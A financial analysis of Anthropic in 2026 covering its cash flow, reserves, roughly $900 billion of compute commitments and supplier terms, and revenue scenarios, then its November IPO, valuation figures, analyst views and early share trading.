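Anthropic's operations had used about $2 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Sirois (2026), who owns Anthropic stock, reported in *Everyone Sees Anthropic’s $104B Loss* that third-quarter cash flow also improved, from an outflow of $511 million in 2025 to an inflow of $2.64 billion in 2026.

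Cash from operations was about $7.9 billion higher than GAAP operating income over the nine months. Stock-based pay and charitable contributions, which use no cash, account for $5.3 billion of the difference. The other $2.5 billion or so probably comes from several sources, including interest and the timing of payments, such as customer prepayments.

Interest may account for much of Anthropic's cash from operations in Q3. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. At 4% a year, that money would earn $1.3 billion a quarter, half of the Q3 cash from operations. That income would not show that selling Claude covers its own costs.

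Equipment is the other main reason profit and cash differ. A company that buys $100 of chips with a five-year life pays $100 immediately but records a cost of $20 a year. Its cash flow is therefore lower than its profit in the first year and higher in the next four.

So far this has made little difference at Anthropic, which rents most of its computers. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that from cash from operations leaves free cash flow of about $3.4 billion for the half. At the same rate of spending, free cash flow for the first nine months would be about $5.9 billion. Anthropic would have had to spend more than $6 billion on equipment in Q3 to push that figure below zero.

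Anthropic was almost certainly not burning cash in 2026 by the usual definition, but this may get harder to judge as it leases more chips. US accounting rules treat some long leases like purchases on credit and count most of the rent as debt repayment, which reduces neither cash from operations nor the usual measure of free cash flow. Investors who want to know whether Anthropic is using up its money will also have to check those repayments.

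### The $146.6 billion of liquidity

Anthropic reported $146.6 billion of liquidity at September 30, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion it could still borrow under a credit facility. Without the credit, which Anthropic would have to repay with interest, the reserves were $131.8 billion.

Even so, among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves at the end of June, according to Williams.

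Anthropic had $20.28 billion at the end of 2025, and its reserves grew by about $112 billion over the next nine months. Most of the increase came from investors, and only about 6% came from operations. The company announced funding rounds of $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May.

Two writers drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's fundraising. Rolfes (2026) wrote in *Anthropic*, a June research note for PitchBook, that the company had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without producing any cumulative free cash flow. He considered this the clearest weakness in the case for buying the shares. Mowshowitz read the S-1 in October and concluded that Anthropic had spent very little, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

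Both were partly right. Mowshowitz's figures imply that since its founding, Anthropic had spent about $10 billion more than its business had brought in, so Rolfes was right about cumulative cash flow. But most of the capital he described as deployed was still in the bank. At the Q3 rate, operations would make up the $10 billion in about a year.

### When the $895.4 billion falls due

The $895.4 billion covers purchase agreements and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It includes leases that have not started and some deals Anthropic signed after September 30. The table uses the dates MarketWatch reported from the amended filing.

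| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $69.8bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7bn | $116bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $447.9bn | $30bn |

Half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and the average amount due each year rises by about two-thirds after the first year. The obligations after 2030 are spread over 15 years and will be much easier to pay if Anthropic is still growing then.

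In another amendment on November 10, before the IPO, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the first year and $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Anthropic also expects to pay for some compute under agreements that do not fix a dollar amount. The $895.4 billion excludes these payments, which Anthropic estimates at $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

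Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded, up from $10.8 billion in June. The September figure is about a fifth of what Anthropic owes in the first year. Customers will probably buy much more than they have promised, since Anthropic sold $17 billion in Q3, but most are not obliged to. Kahn quoted a passage about the commitments in which Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

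### The main suppliers

Anthropic depends on a few very large suppliers. The amounts below come from different versions of the S-1 and may overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

| Supplier | Reported size |
|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom, chip leases | Nearly a third of the $895.4bn |
| Google, cloud services | About $121.3bn |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn through 2029 |
| Amazon | More than $100bn |
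| Oracle | More than $100bn |

Deutscher reported the figures for the leases, Amazon and Oracle. Rijo reported the Google cloud figure, which had risen by almost $7 billion in a week. The SpaceX figure comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also has agreements with Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

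Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its plans from the capacity it orders. It has built software that moves work between four families of chips so that it depends less on any one supplier.

### Which contracts can end early

Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of the commitments either allow termination or take effect only if certain conditions are met. The remaining commitments, about $682 billion, have neither provision. Some of the long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computers.

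The $213.8 billion is a poor measure of what Anthropic could save by canceling, because many of the conditions depend on the supplier, such as whether it can find financing, a site or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic would then owe less, but it might lose capacity it needed. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so these terms would save Anthropic little in the first year.

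The SpaceX agreements are the most important exception. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month. Either side can withdraw with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could leave both agreements by the end of May.

SpaceX probably also supplied most of Anthropic's expensive short-term compute. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer paid it $5.028 billion in Q3, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. The payment nearly matches Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-term compute that quarter, though neither company has confirmed the connection.

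Anthropic's first-year total of $69.8 billion probably includes only the months of SpaceX service that it cannot cancel. Cape Fear Advisors attributed about $45.8 billion of the total to longer-term contracts, which leaves $24 billion, or about $20 billion if the $4.3 billion of conditional and terminable payments is separate. Both figures are close to the roughly $22 billion that Anthropic would pay SpaceX until the earliest exit dates at full delivery. A full year would cost $37 billion, so if Anthropic stays with SpaceX through September 2027, its payments could exceed $69.8 billion by $13 billion to $17 billion.

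In June, when there was only one SpaceX contract, Rolfes estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The right to leave is also a risk to Anthropic, because SpaceX develops its own AI models and could decide it needs the chips more.

### If revenue grows, and if it stalls

Four quarters of revenue at the Q3 level would come to about $67.8 billion, $2 billion less than the first year's committed payments. Anthropic would also have to pay salaries, marketing costs and the cloud companies' share of sales.

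The table compares a case in which revenue stays at the Q3 level with one in which it grows by 20% a quarter, less than half the Q3 rate. Both cases assume that other cash costs stay at about 27 cents per dollar of revenue, as in Q3. They leave out interest, taxes, equipment, any additional compute and the money from the IPO.

| October 2026 to September 2027 | Revenue stalls | Revenue grows 20% a quarter |
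|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.8bn | $109.2bn |
| Committed payments | −$69.8bn | −$69.8bn |
| Other cash costs | −$18.5bn | −$29.8bn |
| **Cash surplus or shortfall** | **−$20.5bn** | **+$9.6bn** |
| Reserves at the end, without the credit line | $111.3bn | $141.4bn |

Anthropic could get through the first year in either case. It would break even on revenue of about $96 billion, which requires growth of about 14% a quarter. Keeping SpaceX for the whole year would turn the surplus in the growth case into a shortfall of $4 billion to $8 billion, still small compared with the reserves.

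The cases differ much more between October 2027 and the end of 2030, when committed payments average $116 billion a year. If revenue were still $67.8 billion, Anthropic would be short by about $67 billion a year, and its reserves would run out around the middle of 2029. They would last somewhat longer if the payments started low and then rose.

Anthropic would need revenue of about $160 billion a year to cover the average payment and its other costs. In the growth case, it would reach that rate by the end of 2027. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, as in Q3, the same payments would correspond to revenue of $200 billion a year. Williams similarly concluded that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its spending.

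Most analysts seem to expect results close to the growth case. Sirois reported in December that 20 analysts' forecasts for 2027 revenue averaged about $130 billion. But Cape Fear Advisors also calculated a slowdown path on which Anthropic earns only $81.7 billion in the four quarters after Q3. Under the table's assumptions, that would leave Anthropic about $10 billion short.

In a real stall, Anthropic would try to cut costs. Less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). But training less would not reduce what Anthropic owes under take-or-pay contracts, so the savings would have to come from contracts it could end or renegotiate. Google and Amazon might agree to easier terms, since they own shares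 in Anthropic and would lose money if it failed.

Dario Amodei addressed this risk at a conference in December 2025, saying that Anthropic bases its compute plans on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. The large reserves fit that approach, but Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since he spoke. Its purchase commitments alone rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in Q3. Outsiders do not know how much growth its 10th-percentile scenario now assumes.

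### Anthropic Direct

Under a newer plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and puts them in data centers dedicated to its own use, instead of renting finished capacity from cloud companies. Partners such as Fluidstack, a data center developer, find the land and power, build the facilities and run them. The first facility opened in 2026.

Under the plan, Anthropic commits to a building and its power supply early, because they take the longest to arrange, and orders most of the chips later, when it has a better idea of demand. If sales disappoint, it may be left with an empty building, but that costs much less than a building full of idle chips.

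Anthropic expects to use this capacity to replace the short-term compute that contributed to its Q3 operating loss. Chips that cost $20 a year on a five-year lease would cost about $30 a year at short notice, given the premium of roughly 50% estimated from the Q3 accounts.

| How long Anthropic needs the chips | Cost of the five-year lease | Cost at short notice |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $100 | $30 |
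| Three years | $100 | $90 |
| Five years | $100 | $150 |

The lease is cheaper only if Anthropic needs the chips for more than about three years and four months. Until now, the cloud company has often carried the risk that demand would end sooner, and the higher short-term price partly compensates it for that risk. Anthropic Direct moves the risk to Anthropic, which has already taken on a lot of it, since its lease payments for the plan total $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

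The power contracts last even longer. Some run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year, while the leases on chips from Broadcom run for five. Anthropic could need three more generations of chips to use power it has already agreed to buy. Some sites will burn natural gas to generate their own electricity, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchases and promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

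The plan also depends on other companies' ability to borrow. Anthropic warned in the November 2 amendment that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that without it they might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver. A week earlier, Elon Musk had written that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that earn money only from AI data centers. Musk has an interest here, because SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out chips. If he is right, Anthropic may have to keep paying SpaceX's prices longer than it planned.

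Anthropic Direct will probably make adjusted profit a worse guide to cash, because Anthropic expects equipment purchases and leases to make up a growing part of its compute spending.

### What analysts made of the risk

Rolfes estimated in the fall that Anthropic was worth about $1.42 trillion. In a note that MarketWatch quoted, he wrote that its value could fall to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue did not scale. MarketWatch pointed out that commitments for that period were $447.5 billion, well below his threshold.

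The margin is smaller than it looks. If Anthropic paid the whole additional $150 billion to $175 billion before 2031, the total would be $598 billion to $623 billion. That is unlikely, because Anthropic expects some of this capacity to start only around the end of the period. But it will probably sign more contracts before 2031, especially if sales grow, so the total could easily pass $600 billion.

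A reduction of $150 billion, or about 11%, also seems low for a case in which revenue falls short. Rolfes was much more pessimistic in June, when investors valued the company at $965 billion. He calculated that it would be worth only $180 billion to $290 billion if its gross margin stayed below 35% and its revenue reached no more than $200 billion in 2030. He counted all compute as a direct cost, which gives a much lower margin than the 80% Anthropic had told investors about. On his measure, the margin fell from about 52% in Q2 to 42% in Q3, and another fall of that size would have taken it below 35%.

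The cash figures support the view of Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research that Anthropic had used its capital efficiently so far. It built a business with $17 billion of quarterly revenue using only about $10 billion of the capital it raised. But it relied mostly on other companies' data centers and had little experience paying for capacity it could not hand back.

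## November and December 2026: the share sale and investors' response

Anthropic began marketing its shares on November 10, 2026, eight days after it published its third-quarter accounts, so investors knew about the adjusted profit and the $567 million operating loss when they decided whether to buy. They bought more shares than Anthropic first offered, and at a higher price, but that price still valued the company at about a quarter less than the $2 trillion discussed in September.

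### From $70 to $83 a share

During a road show, a company and its banks collect orders from investors and use them to set the final price. Anthropic opened its road show by offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or up to $64.4 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

Slightly more ambitious terms had circulated the evening before. According to Parekh, banks received a copy of the filing that listed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each. Within hours, Anthropic said the pricing details were inaccurate, without explaining what was wrong. Parekh saw the change as haggling. Technology stocks had fallen after the midterm elections, and major investors were pushing for a valuation closer to $1 trillion.

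Demand was stronger than that suggests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, still had the original share count and price range. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million shares, 19% more than planned, at $83 each, $5 above the top of the range. The sale totaled about $81.3 billion. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the shares, for about $2 billion, and Anthropic sold the rest.

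Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Parekh put the usual allocation at 5% to 10%.

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC also agreed to buy a total of $26 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price. Most of them earn money, directly or indirectly, when Anthropic buys more compute, so they could benefit from the deal even if the shares did badly. They also settled on the amount before they knew the final price. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence that the shares were worth $83 than other investors' orders are.

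### Why SpaceX's record has two figures

The banks that run an IPO, known as underwriters, usually get an option to buy about 15% more shares from the company at the IPO price. Anthropic's underwriters used the whole option, adding 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced a new total of $93.5 billion when the sale closed on November 20.

A similar option probably explains why some reports say SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June IPO and others say about $86 billion. Adding 15% to $75 billion gives $86.25 billion.

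| | Before the option | With the full option |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $75.0bn | About $86.3bn |
| Anthropic | $81.3bn | $93.5bn |

Anthropic broke the record on either basis. Its $81.3 billion and SpaceX's $86.3 billion are measured on different bases, so comparing them wrongly suggests that Anthropic fell short. Including the private sale to the seven companies, Anthropic's total was $119.5 billion.

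### Why reports of Anthropic's value differ

Some headlines called Anthropic a $1.5 trillion company when it started trading. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reported a lower closing value, even though the share price had risen by 17%.

The two figures are based on different share counts. The first count includes only the shares Anthropic has issued. The other, the "fully diluted" count, adds shares Anthropic may have to issue later, such as those promised to employees. That count probably also includes the shares Amazon can claim through its convertible notes.

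Dividing published valuations by share prices gives rough estimates of both share counts. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, which implies about 13.2 billion issued shares. Parekh's fully diluted value of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share implies about 18 billion shares on that basis. The table applies these estimates to several prices.

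| Share price | Issued shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $78.00 (top of the original range) | $1.03tn | $1.40tn |
| $83.00 (IPO price) | $1.10tn | $1.49tn |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.28tn | $1.75tn |
| $121.04 (close on December 3) | $1.60tn | $2.18tn |

The fully diluted value is usually better for judging the price of the whole business, though it may be slightly too high because some employees will leave before they receive all their shares.

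It is also the right figure to compare with the $965 billion valuation from May. That valuation divided by 18 billion shares is about $54 a share, close to the roughly $53 at which Amazon valued the shares behind its notes in June. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose by about 55% between May and the IPO. Comparing May's valuation with the $1.10 trillion in the table would understate the rise as 14%.

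### The $2 trillion hoped for in September

IPO buyers paid $83 a share, about 25% less than the roughly $111 that a fully diluted value of $2 trillion would have required. According to Parekh, the run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, so the IPO price valued the company at about 18 times sales, compared with 31 times for the September figure.

Anthropic still raised more than the $100 billion it had considered in September. It received $91.6 billion from the IPO and $26 billion from the private sale, or $117.6 billion before fees. Because the price was lower, it had to issue about 1.42 billion shares to raise this money instead of 1.06 billion. The extra shares reduced its earlier shareholders' combined stake by about two percentage points.

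The new money addressed the worry about cash more directly than an adjusted profit could. Together with the $131.8 billion Anthropic held at the end of September, it comes to almost $250 billion. If revenue stayed at its Q3 level, the reserves would last until about the end of 2030 instead of the middle of 2029. But this cash came from investors, so it is not evidence that revenue from customers can cover those payments.

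### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 34% above the IPO price and at a valuation of almost exactly $2 trillion. They fell to about $97 within roughly half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At the close, investors who bought in the IPO were up 17% and those who bought at the open were down 13%.

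The wider market rose and then fell on the same day. Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange's stocks, was up 1.5% just after the open, but EconoTimes reported that it fell 2.3%. Worries about AI pushed major US indexes to seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*.

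On November 24, Anthropic's shares fell nearly 7% to $81.92, slightly below the IPO price, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*. They briefly traded as low as $73.85 before recovering, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

The shares first closed above $100 on November 30, after Dario Amodei published an essay that proposed a framework for AI regulation. He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model until January. Ygal Arounian of the brokerage Wedbush did not expect the delay to materially affect revenue unless it grew longer.

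Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on December 3, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). The next morning they reached a record $124.17, then fell quickly. At 9:47 a.m. in New York, they traded at $114.44, 38% above the IPO price, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

### Investors who bought for growth

The analysts who recommended the shares mostly argued that Anthropic's sales would keep growing rapidly. Scott Berg of the investment bank Needham called the price on November 24 a "generational opportunity" and set a target of $150. He forecast that revenue would grow by 156% in 2027. Chittum also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that revenue would rise from about $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027. Goldman was one of the two lead banks on the IPO, so it is not impartial.

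Goldman's forecast for 2026 looks cautious. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months, so the forecast leaves $18.8 billion for the fourth quarter. Three months at October's run rate would bring in about $20 billion even without further growth, assuming the run rate measures revenue and not orders.

Other firms made longer-term versions of the same argument:

- New Street Research set a target of $105 on the eve of the pricing and expected more than $500 billion of revenue in 2030, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*.
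- Wedbush set a target of $120 and called the stock "the clearest public way to own frontier AI".
- David Hynes of Canaccord Genuity chose $135. He argued that AI is starting to do work that companies now pay people to do, so Anthropic can compete for wage budgets as well as software budgets. Sina Finance's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026) added that he saw the infrastructure commitments as a major risk.

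The research firm Melius made the most specific profit forecast. It expected Anthropic eventually to earn more than $5 a share, with an operating margin above 30%, and set a price target of $155, according to TMTPost's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*. It thought research costs would fall as a share of revenue and that each task would become cheaper to run, but it expected strong growth in earnings per share only in 2029 and 2030.

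Earnings of $5 a share on 18 billion shares would be $90 billion of profit a year. To earn that with a 30% operating margin and a 21% tax rate, Anthropic would need about $380 billion of annual revenue, between five and six times its Q3 pace. Its best quarterly operating margin under GAAP so far was 8%. A difference of a few billion dollars between the adjusted and GAAP results for one quarter matters far more to investors who doubt that the margin will ever reach 30% than to those who believe this forecast.

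Baird started coverage around the beginning of December. Its analyst, Rob Oliver, recommended buying and set a price target about 13% above the share price at the time. He thought investors had become "too bearish" about AI and expected companies to adopt it rapidly over the coming year. He also pointed to Anthropic's popularity with business customers.

By December 1, at least a dozen analysts recommended buying the stock, three were neutral and none recommended selling, MarketWatch reported. Brokerage analysts rarely advise selling any stock, so this was weaker support than it appeared. On December 3, the stock closed above the price targets from New Street and Wedbush, so their "buy" ratings no longer implied a gain unless they raised those targets.

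### Investors who doubted the price

Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management warned investors not to rush in, because too much about Anthropic was still unknown. He was most worried about the cost of computing. He cited a Financial Times column that estimated Anthropic would need more than $600 billion of annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its nearly $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments. That is about nine times its Q3 pace, and New Street's forecast of over $500 billion by 2030 might still fall short of it.

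Any such estimate depends heavily on the profit margin. On $600 billion of revenue, the 30% margin that Melius expects would produce $180 billion of operating profit, while the 14.5% adjusted margin from Q3 would produce $87 billion. Mahoney's objection is therefore partly about whether Anthropic can become far more profitable than it was in either of its two "profitable" quarters.

Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global started coverage without a rating or a price target, Dina reported, and some investors were concerned about slowing growth.

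When the shares fell below $83, Berg compared Anthropic to Facebook, which went public at $38 in 2012, fell to $17.55 within months and then rose for years after showing it could make money from mobile ads. The comparison is a good reason not to read too much into the first week of trading. It is a weaker argument for buying, because Facebook was already profitable under GAAP when it went public and had far smaller spending commitments than Anthropic. Many other companies that fell below their IPO price never recovered.

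### Whether the profit claim affected the price

No one can tell from the share price how much the profit claim mattered. Investors who bought in November could read the filed accounts, so they did not have to rely on what Anthropic had told a few shareholders in September. They were also buying because they expected growth, and the price moved with the rest of the market.

The size of the price swings supports this. Between the IPO and December 4, the share price ranged from $73.85 to $124.17, a difference of 68%, while Anthropic published no new accounts. Some investors may have changed their minds about the existing accounts, but most of the movement must have had other causes.

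A shortage of AI shares may have been one of them. Sam Altman said in the week of the IPO that demand for such shares far exceeded supply, although he had an interest in saying so because OpenAI planned to go public in 2027. The supply of Anthropic stock was small at first because the IPO shares made up less than a tenth of the company's issued shares, and staff could sell only 10% of their holdings on the first day.

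Index funds will also add to demand. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on December 21 under a fast-track rule for new listings, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds with more than $800 billion track the index, AiSeek reported, and they will have to buy the shares. Other investors may buy early because they expect these purchases.

Bad news about AI in general can also push the price down. On December 4, Nvidia fell 8.1% and the Nasdaq Composite was down 2.4% with an hour of trading left. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) linked the decline to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on it. A report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter had added to those doubts.

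Some evidence suggests that investors treated the two companies differently. OpenAI was struggling to complete a private funding round and had cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report that MarketWatch summarized. Investors were concerned about its valuation and its ability to raise cash. Anthropic's smaller losses may have helped it avoid the same trouble, but it was also growing quickly, and its lower-than-expected IPO valuation had put pressure on OpenAI.

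October's events also suggest that growth mattered more than the adjusted profit. After Anthropic confirmed the profit that month, some investors considered a lower valuation because sales were growing more slowly. Still, an adjusted loss would probably have hurt the IPO by strengthening the suspicion that the second quarter was a fluke, and the claim may have mattered mainly because it removed that risk.

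### The next results

Anthropic's first results as a public company will cover the fourth quarter and the whole of 2026. As of November 22, the company had not announced a date for them, according to InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis*. The site got its provisional estimate of February 20, 2027, by adding 90 days to the article's date.

Anthropic must file its annual report by March 31, 2027, although large companies often announce their main figures several weeks earlier. Its registration documents classify it as a "non-accelerated filer", a category that includes newly public companies, and the SEC gives these filers 90 days after the end of their financial year. Unlike the Q3 accounts, the full-year figures in the report must be audited.
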